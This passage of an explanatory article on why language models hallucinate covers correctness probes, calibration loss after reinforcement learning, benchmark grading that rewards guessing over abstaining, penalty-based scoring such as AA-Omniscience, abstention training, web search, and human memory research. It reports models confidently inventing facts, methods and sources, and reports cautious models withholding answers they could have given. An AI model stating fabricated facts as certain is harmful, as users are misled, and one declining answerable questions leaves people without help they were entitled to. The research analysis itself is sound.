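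The kind of fact requested may also affect whether a model answers or says it does not know. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) proposes that models represent some relations by a simple general scheme that can produce a plausible value for almost any subject. This could make it harder for a model to detect that the specific fact is missing.

Some researchers train probes to predict whether a model's answer will be right. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) tested three small models on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and found the best signal near the middle of the network. A single direction captured much of that signal, but more flexible probes did better in every model.

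A successful probe may only be detecting that a question looks hard. Kazei tested for this by comparing probes with classifiers that saw only the question. On the PopQA question set, the probe for Llama 3.2 3B was 24.9 percentage points more accurate than the best question-only classifier, while the probe for Qwen3-1.7B was only 4.4 points more accurate. Model size doesn't seem to explain the difference, because Qwen3-4B has more parameters than the Llama model and its probe was only 5.8 points more accurate. When Kazei applied the probes to other question sets, Llama's kept 81% of its advantage over always guessing the more common outcome, while the probes for Qwen and Gemma lost all of theirs.

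Signals of truth may also depend on the task. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), a direction that separated true from false statements about simple facts also worked on other questions that required retrieving facts, but much less well when the model had to count them. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) cites similar findings and concludes that internal vectors mostly do not contain more knowledge than the model's output reveals.

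### What confidence adds

Measures of confidence apply to the answer, so they could in principle catch a false answer about a familiar person. The simplest measure is to ask the model how sure it is, but this can fail completely, as it did with Apple's on-device model. Kadavath and colleagues argued in 2022 that language models "mostly know what they know", and the good calibration of GPT-4's base model on multiple-choice questions partly supports this. But a user's question usually doesn't come with a list of possible answers.

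The probabilities of the generated tokens are also a poor guide to whether an answer is correct. In Kazei's test of Qwen3-1.7B, the average token had a probability of about 0.90 in correct answers and 0.86 in the rest, and the two groups overlapped heavily. Most words in a false sentence are easy to predict, and "As of my knowledge cutoff" is a very probable phrase.

Comparing several answers to the same question works better. Brzezinka sampled five answers per question and measured how much they differed in meaning, which is called semantic entropy. Given one entity that a model usually got wrong and one that it usually got right, the answers about the entity it usually got wrong varied more 76–81% of the time, depending on the model. The familiarity probe was better at separating real names from invented ones, but it predicted wrong answers less consistently. The probe works before the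 model writes anything, so software could use it to start a web search instead of having the model answer.

Internal signals of confidence can also appear while a model is reasoning. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested a model that runs the same layers repeatedly. A probe read the model's internal vectors 48 tokens into its reasoning, on attempts where it had not yet stated an answer. Given one attempt that would end in a correct answer and one that would not, the probe ranked the correct one higher 76% of the time, compared with 52% for simple features of the text. However, only 45 of the 412 attempts ended in a wrong answer, and across questions the probe did not beat every predictor that used the visible text.

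### A failure of control or of knowledge?

Nguyen and colleagues describe hallucination as a failure of control rather than knowledge, in which a model has the information that it should abstain but answers anyway. The claim is well supported for some unanswerable questions, because the margin, the circuit and the impossibility direction all carry this information. The small models that Kim and colleagues tested also abstained far more often when the instructions allowed it.

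The unanswerable questions in Nguyen and colleagues' tests either have no definitive answer or come without a passage needed to answer them. A model can often recognise such questions from their wording or from the documents supplied, but a question about an obscure person's birthday looks the same whether or not the model has learned the date. The paper explicitly excludes wrong answers to answerable questions, which include most of the false dates, titles and biographies that people get from chatbots.

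For those questions, the evidence that a model has an unused warning signal is much weaker. When Kazei looked only at obscure facts from before the training cutoff, the correctness probe for Qwen3-1.7B did slightly worse than a classifier that saw only the question. Llama's probe seemed to beat the classifier, but its advantage could be due to chance. If a model has no reliable signal that it lacks a particular fact, better control over abstention won't help. Even perfect control would only replace the false answer with "I don't know", because the model would still lack the fact.

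The size of the models tested is another reason for caution. The evidence for the circuit comes from models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, although a policy trained in the same way also helped in two models with 27 and 35 billion. Du and Hu detected impossible questions in models with up to 70 billion parameters, but their most careful steering tests stopped at 14 billion. Leading models have far more parameters and have stored many more facts, so they are more likely to have stored the requested fact about a familiar name. This could make their internal signals more reliable, but the published experiments on small models can't establish that.

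Llama 3.2 3B had a much clearer correctness signal than the larger Qwen3-4B, which suggests that the signal depends on more than model size. Kazei considers post-training the most plausible explanation, because Meta trained Llama 3 models to decline questions that they had answered confidently and wrongly. Testing this would require giving the same base model different post-training, which Kazei has not yet done.

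## How later training, grading and web search change the readiness to guess

A base model imitates text whose writers mostly knew what they were writing about, so it tends not to admit ignorance. Post-training can change this, and post-trained models now differ greatly in how often they guess. The difference comes partly from what developers reward and partly from what the best-known tests measure.

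### Learning to answer from examples

Most example responses used in instruction tuning are answers. The person who wrote a response could look the fact up, but the model has only its parameters. Suppose an example gives 9 May as the birthday of an obscure novelist. If the model learned the date in pretraining, it only has to learn to state it when asked. If it didn't, it can lower its training loss by memorising the date or by becoming more likely to answer any such question with a date. The second change also affects its answers about novelists who are not in the examples.

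In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned a model on factual questions and varied the share whose answers it could not already give. The model learned these new answers much more slowly than the ones it could already give. Its wrong answers to other questions increased roughly in proportion to the number of new answers it had learned. Kalai and colleagues note that this kind of fine-tuning can lower the hallucination rate at first and raise it later, so the result depends on when developers stop training.

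Later work suggests that some of these errors come from forgetting and not from a new tendency to guess. When Zucchet and colleagues trained a small model only on new people, it quickly lost most of its old facts. Forgetting and guessing are hard to tell apart, because both produce a wrong answer to a question the model could previously answer.

Preference training can increase or reduce hallucination. Reasoning from incentives rather than measurements, *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that a model will learn to produce detailed fabrications if the reward favours long, confident answers over accurate ones. But Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that training on human or automatic feedback reduces hallucinations such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Raters can probably recognise a well-known myth more easily than a wrong date in the life of someone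 they have never heard of.

### GPT-4 before and after reinforcement learning

The best-known evidence that post-training affects calibration is a pair of histograms OpenAI published in 2023. OpenAI gave GPT-4 multiple-choice questions with four options and grouped the options by the probability the model assigned them. The base model was almost perfectly calibrated, but the model was visibly miscalibrated after reinforcement learning.

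A common summary of such a chart is the expected calibration error. If group b contains n_b of the N predictions, it is

error = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |share right in b − average confidence in b|

OpenAI reported that the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 0.7 percentage points in the base model to 7.4 after reinforcement learning.

A likely reason is that rewarding right answers favours always giving the most probable answer. Suppose a model gives option A a probability of 60% and option B 40%, and each is right that often. If the model draws its answers in those proportions, it will be right 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. If it always answers A, it will be right 60% of the time. Training that rewards only right answers therefore pushes the probability of A towards 100%, although A is still wrong in 40% of cases.

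A model can be poorly calibrated in this sense without hallucinating more. The bound on pretraining errors implies that a model that never hallucinates must be poorly calibrated. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose a different standard for assistants, *behavioural calibration*. The model should answer when its chance of being right is above a stated threshold and abstain otherwise, but it doesn't have to report a probability. Testers can check this by comparing its right and wrong answers at several thresholds.

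### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing therefore earns more on average than abstaining if the guess has any chance of being right, even the 1 in 365 chance of guessing a birthday. A model that admits ignorance will score lower than an otherwise identical model that always guesses.

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations survive post-training because developers choose training data, methods and finished models partly by their scores on well-known benchmarks. On these benchmarks, a method that replaces wrong guesses with "I don't know" can look like a step backwards. Kalai and colleagues compare models developed this way to students who are always sitting an exam.

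"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten influential benchmarks, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine grade answers as right or wrong and give essentially no credit for abstaining. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model rates replies on a ten-point scale. Its instructions give 3 or 4 points to a reply that does not help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations, so an honest "I don't know" may score lower than a partly invented answer.

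More detailed grading does not always catch false statements either. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) reports a test in which researchers inserted clinically meaningful errors into medical answers, then graded the original and altered answers with the rubrics of three benchmarks. The most common result was a tie, and sometimes the altered answer scored higher.

Accuracy can be misleading, as a test of two OpenAI models shows. Kalai and colleagues gave both the 4,326 SimpleQA questions, first with no instruction about guessing and then with an instruction to always make a best guess.

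| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, no instruction | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, no instruction | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Without the instruction, o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. GPT-5-mini is slightly more accurate than o4-mini when both are given the instruction, so its lower score without it was due to abstaining rather than to less knowledge.

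The table also shows that GPT-5-mini mostly abstained on questions it would have got wrong. When it was free to abstain, 43% of the answers it gave were correct. Instructing it to guess raised the share of correct answers by 5.8 percentage points and the share of wrong answers by 55.9, so about one in eleven of the extra answers was correct.

### A penalty for wrong answers

If a wrong answer costs L points and an abstention scores zero, answering is worth p − L(1 − p) on average. This is positive only when

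p > L / (1 + L)

To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, the tester therefore sets the penalty at L = t/(1 − t).

| Confidence threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 9 |

At t = 0.75, for example, a wrong answer loses 3 points. Answering at 80% confidence gains a model 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2 points on average, while answering at 70% confidence changes its score by 0.7 − 3 × 0.3 = −0.2 points on average. (The 2025 version of the paper misprints this penalty as 2.) Testers can get the same effect without negative scores by giving 75% credit for an abstention.

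Penalties like these are much older than language models. India's JEE and NEET entrance exams use or have used them, as did earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues also propose stating the scoring rule in each question, which they call an open rubric. Without it, the question doesn't show the size of the penalty, and a model that answers whenever it is 60% sure will do well if the penalty is 1 and badly if it is 9. They also propose using such rules in the main benchmarks, because separate hallucination tests have attracted little attention.

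One test of this used a simple method for reducing hallucinations. A model answers each question twice, compares the answers, and abstains if they conflict. The table shows the results on SimpleQA without a stated scoring rule. The error rates were calculated from the published accuracy and the score with a penalty of 1.

| Model | Right, before → after | Wrong, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
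| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

The method removed between a third and two thirds of the wrong answers, but accuracy fell in every model, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. Under open rubrics, the method raised the scores of all four models at every penalty. The improvement at a penalty of zero is partly due to a change the researchers made to the method, which had the model pick the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

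Stating the penalty also helped without the method. With a penalty of 1, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But with penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero when they used only the stated rule. They were still much too confident, since they would have scored higher by declining every question.

### Objections to the grading argument

Users rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before it answers, so a model could learn to obey a stated threshold in tests and still guess in ordinary conversation. Kalai and colleagues accept that tests without a stated rule are closer to normal use, and that such tests could measure whether a model can judge for itself how serious an error would be. For this reason, *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) uses a hidden scoring rule to test commercial products that answer questions from retrieved documents. It deducts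 4 points for a wrong answer, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 80%. The products receive only the questions, so the test measures how readily they abstain as sold.

Any fixed penalty for wrong answers is also somewhat arbitrary. A wrong expansion of an acronym does less harm than a wrong capacity limit for a lift, and overstating that limit is worse than understating it. Kalai and colleagues reply that a stated penalty at least makes the grading objective, and that testers can use several penalties. They also acknowledge that dividing answers into right, wrong and "I don't know" leaves out hedged ones such as "I would guess 1912".

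Another option is to measure calibration, meaning how accurate a model's stated confidence is, as Humanity's Last Exam does alongside accuracy. But a model that always reports 0% confidence gets a perfect calibration score if all its answers are wrong and the worst possible score if they are all right.

It is less clear how much of the guessing is due to benchmarks. The experiments show that accuracy scores penalise abstention, but not that this pressure made any particular model guess. Base models guess before they are trained for any benchmark. And o4-mini declined 3% of the questions while GPT-5-mini declined 63%, though the same company developed both and faced much the same leaderboards each time. Accuracy scores are probably one of several influences, and developers can evidently resist this one.

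Better grading also can't help a model decline the right questions if the model assigns the same confidence to a date it learned in training and one it made up.

### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, built a benchmark that penalises wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. A language-model agent wrote the questions from authoritative publications, then removed or revised any that were too easy or ambiguous. For example, it changed "What error is thrown in the example of super.prop?", which makes sense only to someone with the source open, into a question about a specific JavaScript operation.

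Models answer without search or documents. They are instructed to answer only if confident and told that abstaining is better than being wrong. Another model then grades each reply. For example, the correct answer to a question about the heat content of a type of coke, to one decimal place, is 24.8. A reply of "25" is graded partially correct, and "28.0" is graded incorrect. If the model replies that it isn't certain, the question counts as not attempted.

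Let c, p, i and a be the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted questions, and N their total. The three measures are

accuracy = c / N

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / N

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, not among all its answers. The net score subtracts a point for each wrong answer, so guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%. The score ranges from −100 to 100. A model that declined every question would score zero, which would have placed it fourth out of 36 in the first results.

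At the launch in November 2025, only three models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus led with a net score of 4.8 and an accuracy of 36%. Grok 4 and GPT-5 were more accurate, at 39%, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of 26% and an accuracy of only 16%.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis released a revised version of the benchmark without the questions that had become too easy. The new version has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Most models score lower on it, so earlier and later results are not directly comparable. Across 86 models, scores on the public questions were on average only 0.2 points below those on the private ones, which suggests that developers have not gained much by training on the public questions.

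According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 leads the revised test at its maximum effort setting, with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The difference between the two is the share of questions it answered wrongly:

79% − 67% = 12%

It failed to answer 21% of the questions correctly, so its hallucination rate is about 12/21, or 57%. Because the published figures are rounded, the rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%. Gemini 4 Argon has a hallucination rate of 4% at its high setting, and LFM3-1.7B, which has only 1.7 billion parameters, has a rate of 8%.

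These figures don't make the small model more trustworthy. If it answered 5% of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 8% of the rest, it would be wrong on 7.6% of all questions, so most of its answers would be false. About 87% of the answers that Fable 5.2 gives are right. The small model's low rate would show only that it usually declines when it lacks an answer, and on a hard test it nearly always lacks one.

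Developers can change how much a model knows without changing its willingness to abstain, and vice versa. Artificial Analysis (2026) finds that accuracy rises strongly with size among models whose developers publish their parameters, but reliability doesn't follow the same pattern. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reports that, at the benchmark's launch, Llama 3.1 405B had a higher net score than larger versions of Kimi K2 because it guessed less.

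A very knowledgeable model may have more trouble recognising what it doesn't know. The questions it misses are the hardest ones, and they often concern subjects it knows a lot about. If the internal signals that lead a model to decline depend partly on whether a name is familiar, they may fail on these questions. No experiment has tested this explanation on the leading models, and their developers don't publish how they trained them to abstain.

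The hallucination rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose Fable 5.2 began to answer correctly 1% of the questions, all of which it had previously declined. Its accuracy would rise to 80% and its wrong answers would stay at 12%, but its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 60%, because wrong answers would make up a larger share of the questions it still missed. The firm's overall Intelligence Index gives accuracy a weight of 10% and the absence of hallucination a weight of 5%, so the improvement would slightly lower their combined contribution to the model's score, from 10.04 points to 10.00.

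A model can become more accurate and also hallucinate at a higher rate. Artificial Analysis (2026) found this with two earlier versions of Fable on the old questions. Accuracy rose from 65.4% in Fable 5 to 67.2% in Fable 5.1, while the hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. The net score stayed the same because the extra right answers and the extra wrong answers cancelled out.

Progress since the launch has come mainly from broader factual knowledge. Claude 4.1 Opus, the first leader, answered about 31% of all questions wrongly, compared with 12% for today's leader, Fable 5.2, on a harder set. But Claude 4.1 Opus had the lower hallucination rate, at 48%. Fable 5.2 makes far fewer errors because it has far fewer gaps in its knowledge, and it seems no more likely to decline to answer when a question falls in one of those gaps.

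### Training a model to decline

Developers can train a model to decline questions by giving it examples that match the gaps in its knowledge. For Llama 3, Meta took passages from the pretraining data and had the model write factual questions about them. The model then answered each question several times without the passage, and an automatic judge compared the answers with the text. When the answers were consistently informative but wrong, Meta created a refusal as a training example. The model learns from these to decline questions it tends to get wrong, whereas ordinary example dialogues reflect what their human writers knew.

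Reinforcement learning can build the penalty rule into the reward. *TruthRL* (2025) rewards right answers most, abstentions less and hallucinations least. It reduced hallucinations by 28.9% compared with ordinary reinforcement learning across four sets of factual questions. If the rewards are 1, 0 and −1, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the model's confidence is above 50%, as in AA-Omniscience.

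Another method trains the model to state how sure it is. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani and colleagues have the model give an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. With c = 1 for a right answer and c = 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

reward = c − (q − c)²

If an answer has probability p of being right and the model reports confidence q, the average deduction is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is smallest when q = p. The model therefore does best by reporting its true chance of being right. The average reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p², which is larger for answers that are more likely to be right, so the model can't raise its reward by deliberately giving a wrong answer and reporting zero confidence in it.

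In experiments by Damani and colleagues, this method substantially improved calibration with no loss of accuracy, while ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse. However, the model still answers every question, so the reader or some software has to decide what to do with an answer given with 20% confidence.

Training for reasoning can undo some of the caution. *AbstentionBench* (2025), by Kirichenko and colleagues, tested 20 models on questions they should decline to answer, such as those with missing information or a false premise. Training for reasoning reduced the models' ability to abstain by 24% on average, even on mathematics and science. Rewarding correct final answers does not train a model to recognize problems that have no answer.

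The main drawback of caution is that a model also declines questions it could have answered. When Kalai and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.5 to make its best guess, its accuracy on SimpleQA rose from 37% to 46%. The gain for GPT-5-mini was smaller, but it still withheld more than a quarter of the answers it could have got right. Whether caution is worth this loss depends on the use. A guess with a 20% chance of being right may be welcome to someone trying to remember the name of a film, but not to a lawyer looking for a precedent.

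Declining to answer can also make a model seem to know less than it does. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Claude Opus 4.5 answered 30.6% of the questions correctly from memory, far behind the older GPT-4.1 at 51.5%. Some of that gap may come from questions Claude chose not to answer, since it declined about a third of those in the SimpleQA test, but we can't tell how much from accuracy alone.

### What web search changes

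A search tool lets a model find facts that its parameters lack. Without search, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered about 38% of the simple questions in the SimpleQA test correctly and about 61% wrongly. In March 2025, OpenAI reported that a version with web search answered 90% correctly, and therefore at most 10% wrongly. SimpleQA suits search particularly well because its writers chose questions whose answers they had found on the web. OpenAI had also tuned the search version for the task, so some of the gain may come from that tuning.

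Search also reduces the differences between models. The FACTS results from December 2025 give a separate score for each way of answering.

| Model | From memory | With search | From a supplied document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% | 69.6% |
| OpenAI o3 | 57.1% | 74.8% | 36.2% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.6% | 73.2% | 62.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 67.9% | 58.3% |

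Among the 15 models tested, scores from memory ranged from 16% to 76%, while scores with search ranged only from 60% to 84%. A model that stores few facts can do nearly as well as one that stores many if it can look them up. Even the best model failed to accurately answer about one search question in six. Each column uses different questions, so the gap between two columns does not measure the benefit of search.

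A model with a search tool must first decide whether to use it. This is much the same as deciding whether to abstain, because both depend on detecting gaps in the model's own knowledge. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that misjudges its knowledge may search unnecessarily and answer from memory when it should have searched. They suggest that a model like Claude 4.5 Haiku, which had relatively little factual knowledge but often abstained instead of guessing, may be a good choice for systems that pass difficult questions to other tools.

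A model that searches the web also needs stored knowledge to choose what to search for. Artificial Analysis gives the example of a programmer who asks about "MCP", meaning the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to other software. A model that has never learned the term may search for "Multi Client Persistence" and get results about the wrong subject.

When a web search finds nothing useful, as it would for a birthday that nobody has published, the model must still either guess or say it doesn't know, and right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing. The guess may be harder to detect, since readers may assume that an answer given after a search came from a web page.

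The pages a search finds may be wrong or conflict with each other. A model that looks up Adam Kalai's dissertation could find the Mathematics Genealogy Project's entry and report the title listed there, which differs from the one on the dissertation itself. The model would have the title wrong even though it quoted its source correctly. To avoid the error, it would have to find a second source and judge which is more reliable.

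Models also misreport pages that are correct. In the FACTS test with supplied documents, even the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 74.2%. OpenAI's o3 scored 74.8% with search but 36.2% when writing a longer response based on a document. A long response contains many statements to which the model can add details from its parameters, whereas a short answer requires it to find only one fact on a page.

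## How human knowledge and recall differ

People also answer questions from a limited memory and make things up. They know far fewer facts than a large language model but are usually better at noticing when they don't know something. Psychologists have measured both abilities, and their experiments on false memory show which model errors have a human counterpart.

### How much one person remembers

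In 1986, the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated the capacity of human memory from what people could show they remembered, without relying on assumptions about the brain. Merkle (1988), in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, describes the method. Landauer collected experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words and music, then took a test minutes or days later. People who had never seen the material often took the same test, which showed how many answers came from guessing. Landauer converted the difference into bits and divided it by the study time. The result was about two bits per second for every kind of material. For someone who is awake 16 hours a day for 70 years, that makes

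2 × 57,600 × 365 × 70 ≈ 2.9 billion bits

or about 370 megabytes, if nothing more is lost after the test.

Landauer also used other methods, such as estimating how many words Stanford students knew and allowing 30–50 bits for each. *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019) reports that these methods all gave a total of around a billion bits, and also cites a detailed critique of the work. The paper's own estimate, which covers only language, is 12.5 million bits for an adult English speaker, nearly all of it for the meanings of about 40,000 words and idioms.

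Estimates based on the brain's structure are far higher. Neuroscience News' *Why the Hard Drive Analogy Fails for Human Memory* mentions a figure of about a petabyte (8 million billion bits) but calls it somewhat misleading, because the brain constantly reorganises what it holds. Memory tests are a better guide to how many questions people can answer, and they sometimes show that people remember surprisingly little. In one experiment, 19 people walked a set route for about an hour and could later barely tell detailed events of their own walk from those of someone else's.

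At 2 bits per parameter, the billion bits in Landauer's estimate of human memory would fit in a model with 500 million parameters. The 38.4 million facts that the GPTKB project drew from GPT-5.1 take up to 1.9 billion bits, so they alone may need as much space as everything in Landauer's estimate, which also covers faces, places and melodies. A person writing down one fact every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would need more than 36 years to produce them all.

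Test scores show a similar gap. When Hendrycks and colleagues introduced the MMLU test in 2020, online workers without special training got 34.5% of the four-option questions right. If they guessed whenever they didn't know, they knew only about 13% of the answers:

(0.345 − 0.25) / 0.75 ≈ 0.13

Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts, each tested in their own field, would score about 90% on MMLU. GPT-5-mini scores about the same across all 57 subjects.

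Much of this breadth comes from the amount of text in the training data. Someone who reads 240 words a minute for two hours a day gets through about 630 million words in 60 years. Developers have trained even an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, roughly 20,000 times as much.

Quiz champions know much more than the average person and choose well when to answer. The engineers who built IBM's Watson, a computer that played the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, studied past games and reported in 2010 that winners typically answered 40–50% of the clues and were right 85–95% of the time. Winners know more than the share of clues they answered suggests, because contestants must buzz in before their opponents to answer. But they lose money for wrong answers, and winners' high accuracy shows that they rarely buzz in without knowing the answer.

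### Knowing a fact without its surroundings

A person usually learns an obscure fact while learning about something larger. Someone who can name Heike Kamerlingh Onnes as the first person to liquefy helium has probably read about low-temperature physics and can explain why anyone wanted liquid helium. Teachers rely on this when they set an exam. A student who answers twenty questions correctly probably knows much of the rest of the course.

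A precise, correct answer is weaker evidence of related knowledge when it comes from a language model than when it comes from a person. DeepSeek V4 Pro gave the correct founding year of the Hackergame contest and then invented the titles of its puzzles. GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name her son. A person who knew either fact would rarely make the accompanying mistake.

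People also tend to lose details before they lose the outline. In a study of former students of a cognitive psychology course, memory for researchers' names faded faster than memory for concepts. Memory for general facts stayed at the same above-chance level however long ago the students had taken the course. Someone whose knowledge has faded this way can still explain a theory and will often know that they have forgotten the name, whereas a model that lacks the name can still supply one in the same tone as the explanation.

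This difference between people and models is a matter of degree, since quiz players memorise isolated facts and models often know a great deal about the subjects they get partly wrong. Nobody seems to have tested people and models on the same obscure facts and on related facts, so the size of the difference is unknown.

People can also learn a fact from a single mention, whereas the models that stored 2 bits per parameter had trained on each fact about 1,000 times. Park (2026) argues in *Position* that language models therefore resemble human implicit memory, which builds habits and skills through repetition. Explicit memory, which depends on the brain's hippocampus, can store a new event after one exposure. Park thinks models need something like explicit memory before they can monitor their own knowledge.

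The comparison is awkward for facts, because psychologists class knowledge of facts as explicit memory too. They call it semantic memory, as distinct from episodic memory of personal experiences. Jia and colleagues instead compare a model's parameters to the neocortex, where the brain slowly builds up general knowledge, and a search tool to the hippocampus. This analogy fits a model's store of facts better, but it doesn't explain why people notice gaps in their own general knowledge.

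### The feeling of knowing

People can often tell that they know something even when they can't recall it. In 1965, Joseph Hart asked students general-knowledge questions. When they couldn't answer one, he asked whether they would recognise the answer, then gave them four options. They chose correctly about three quarters of the time when they had expected to recognise the answer and a little over 40% of the time when they had not, compared with 25% for guessing. The students' *feeling of knowing* was therefore informative about their memory, though it was often wrong.

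Roger Brown and David McNeill studied a stronger version of this feeling in 1966. They read definitions of 49 uncommon words to 56 students and asked those who felt a word was on the tip of their tongue to write down whatever they could about it. These students guessed the first letter correctly 57% of the time. For "sextant", a navigational instrument, they thought of words similar in meaning, such as "astrolabe" and "compass", and in sound, such as "secant" and "sextet".

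These near misses resemble ChatGPT's partly correct answer about Adam Kalai's dissertation. But the students knew that "sextet" was wrong and kept searching, while ChatGPT gave its near miss as the title. A model that thinks before answering can do a similar search.

People can also recognise quickly that they don't know something. Most can say immediately that they don't know whether Margaret Thatcher used an electric toothbrush. In a 1981 study by Sam Glucksberg and Michael McCloskey, people learned a set of sentences, some of which stated that a fact was unknown. They took longer to answer "don't know" about those facts than about facts the sentences hadn't mentioned. Apparently, they answered at once when a first search of memory found nothing relevant, and had to think when it found something.

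This ability has a weakness that language models share. In an experiment by Lynne Reder and Frank Ritter, published in 1992, people saw arithmetic problems such as 23 × 47 and had less than a second to decide whether to recall the answer or work it out. After seeing a problem many times, they often chose to recall the answer to a new one with the same numbers, such as 23 + 47, although they had never learned it. The familiar numbers were enough to produce a feeling of knowing. Claude 3.5 Haiku made a similar mistake when it answered a question about Andrej Karpathy's papers although only his name was familiar.

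People can also remember more than they feel they do. The former psychology students who took the course longest ago did not realise how much of it they still remembered accurately.

### Remembering where a fact came from

Sloan (2025), in *Knowledge and memory*, describes asking Claude how to do something with a library for the Ruby programming language. Claude invented three methods in a row. Sloan would have guessed the same names, and thinks most Ruby programmers would too, because the names follow Ruby's usual patterns. But Sloan found "no record of ever learning them", and so did not guess.

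Sloan attributes this to episodic memory. People remember learning things, or at least retain some trace of it, whereas a model's parameters are closer to an inheritance, like DNA. On this view, models will keep hallucinating until they live in the world and accumulate experiences.

The explanation is probably too simple, though many people will recognise the experience in the example. A person can evidently know a fact without remembering how they learned it. Most people are sure that Paris is the capital of France, but few remember learning it. Park cites research on patients with damage to the hippocampus who remember events poorly but whose knowledge of facts is intact. Some models, such as GPT-5-mini, have also learned to decline many of the questions they would get wrong, without living in the world.

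Remembering where information came from helps people avoid errors. In 1989, Larry Jacoby and colleagues had people read a list of made-up names, such as Sebastian Weisdorf, and then judge whether various names belonged to famous people. Shortly after reading the list, participants could remember which names were on it and rule them out. A day later, they were more likely to call the same names famous, because the names still seemed familiar but participants had forgotten why.

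A language model is always in something like the position of a person who knows a fact but can't remember where they learned it. Pretraining adjusts the same parameters for every document and keeps no record of which document changed them. If a user asks where the model learned a fact, the model generates that answer too, and the source it names may not exist.

### Can models tell their own words from a user's?

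*Reality monitoring* means keeping track of what one has perceived and what one has imagined. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, tested it in six open models, ranging from Gemma 3 12B to Llama 3.3 70B and a Llama 4 model, using word pairs from research on human memory. In half of the trials, the model received both words and repeated the second. In the other half, it received only the first word and supplied another. In both cases, it then had to identify whether the second word had come from the user or from itself, and rate its confidence from 1 to 6.

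In the first experiment, the source question came immediately. All six models correctly identified the source of every word they had generated, but some did much worse on words from the user. Gemma 3 12B identified only 48% of these correctly when the subtasks came in separate turns. Copying was part of the problem. When that model had to do everything in one turn, it replaced the user's word with a different one 63% of the time, so its answer about the source referred to a word the user had never supplied.

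In the second experiment, the models completed 10 or 20 word pairs before any source questions, as people do in studies of memory. The averages for the six models were:

| Condition | Words from the user | Words from the model |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 76% | 38% |
| Feedback after each answer | 57% | 57% |

A model that guessed at random would score 50% in every cell. Without feedback, most of the models tended to attribute any word to the user and could barely tell the user's words from their own. Llama 3.3 70B did much better. After feedback, Gemma 3 12B began attributing its own words to the user and the user's words to itself. Across all the models, average confidence was almost the same for right and wrong answers.

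People also tend to mistake words they imagined for words they saw. In earlier research, they were as confident in their wrong answers about imagined words as in their right ones. Ranjan and colleagues make only a rough comparison with people because the human experiments differed in design and length.

The comparison is also limited because a person has to remember the word pairs, while a model can normally look back at them in the text of the conversation. Ranjan and colleagues used the software's default limit on how much text the models could take in. If that limit was too low, the earliest pairs may have dropped out, and some of the errors would then reflect missing text. The experiment also shows only that models can lose track of who said what within a conversation. That matters in long exchanges, but it doesn't test whether a model can tell a fact it learned in training from one it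 has just made up.

### How people remember things that never happened

People partly reconstruct what they remember. In a study published in 1932, Frederic Bartlett had people in Cambridge read *The War of the Ghosts*, a Native American story, and retell it after 15 minutes and again after days, months or years. Their versions became shorter and more conventional. Canoes became boats, hunting seals became fishing, and the ghosts, which made little sense to the readers, often disappeared. Bartlett gave examples but no statistics. Erik Bergman and Henry Roediger repeated the procedure in 1999 and found that major distortions increased over six months.

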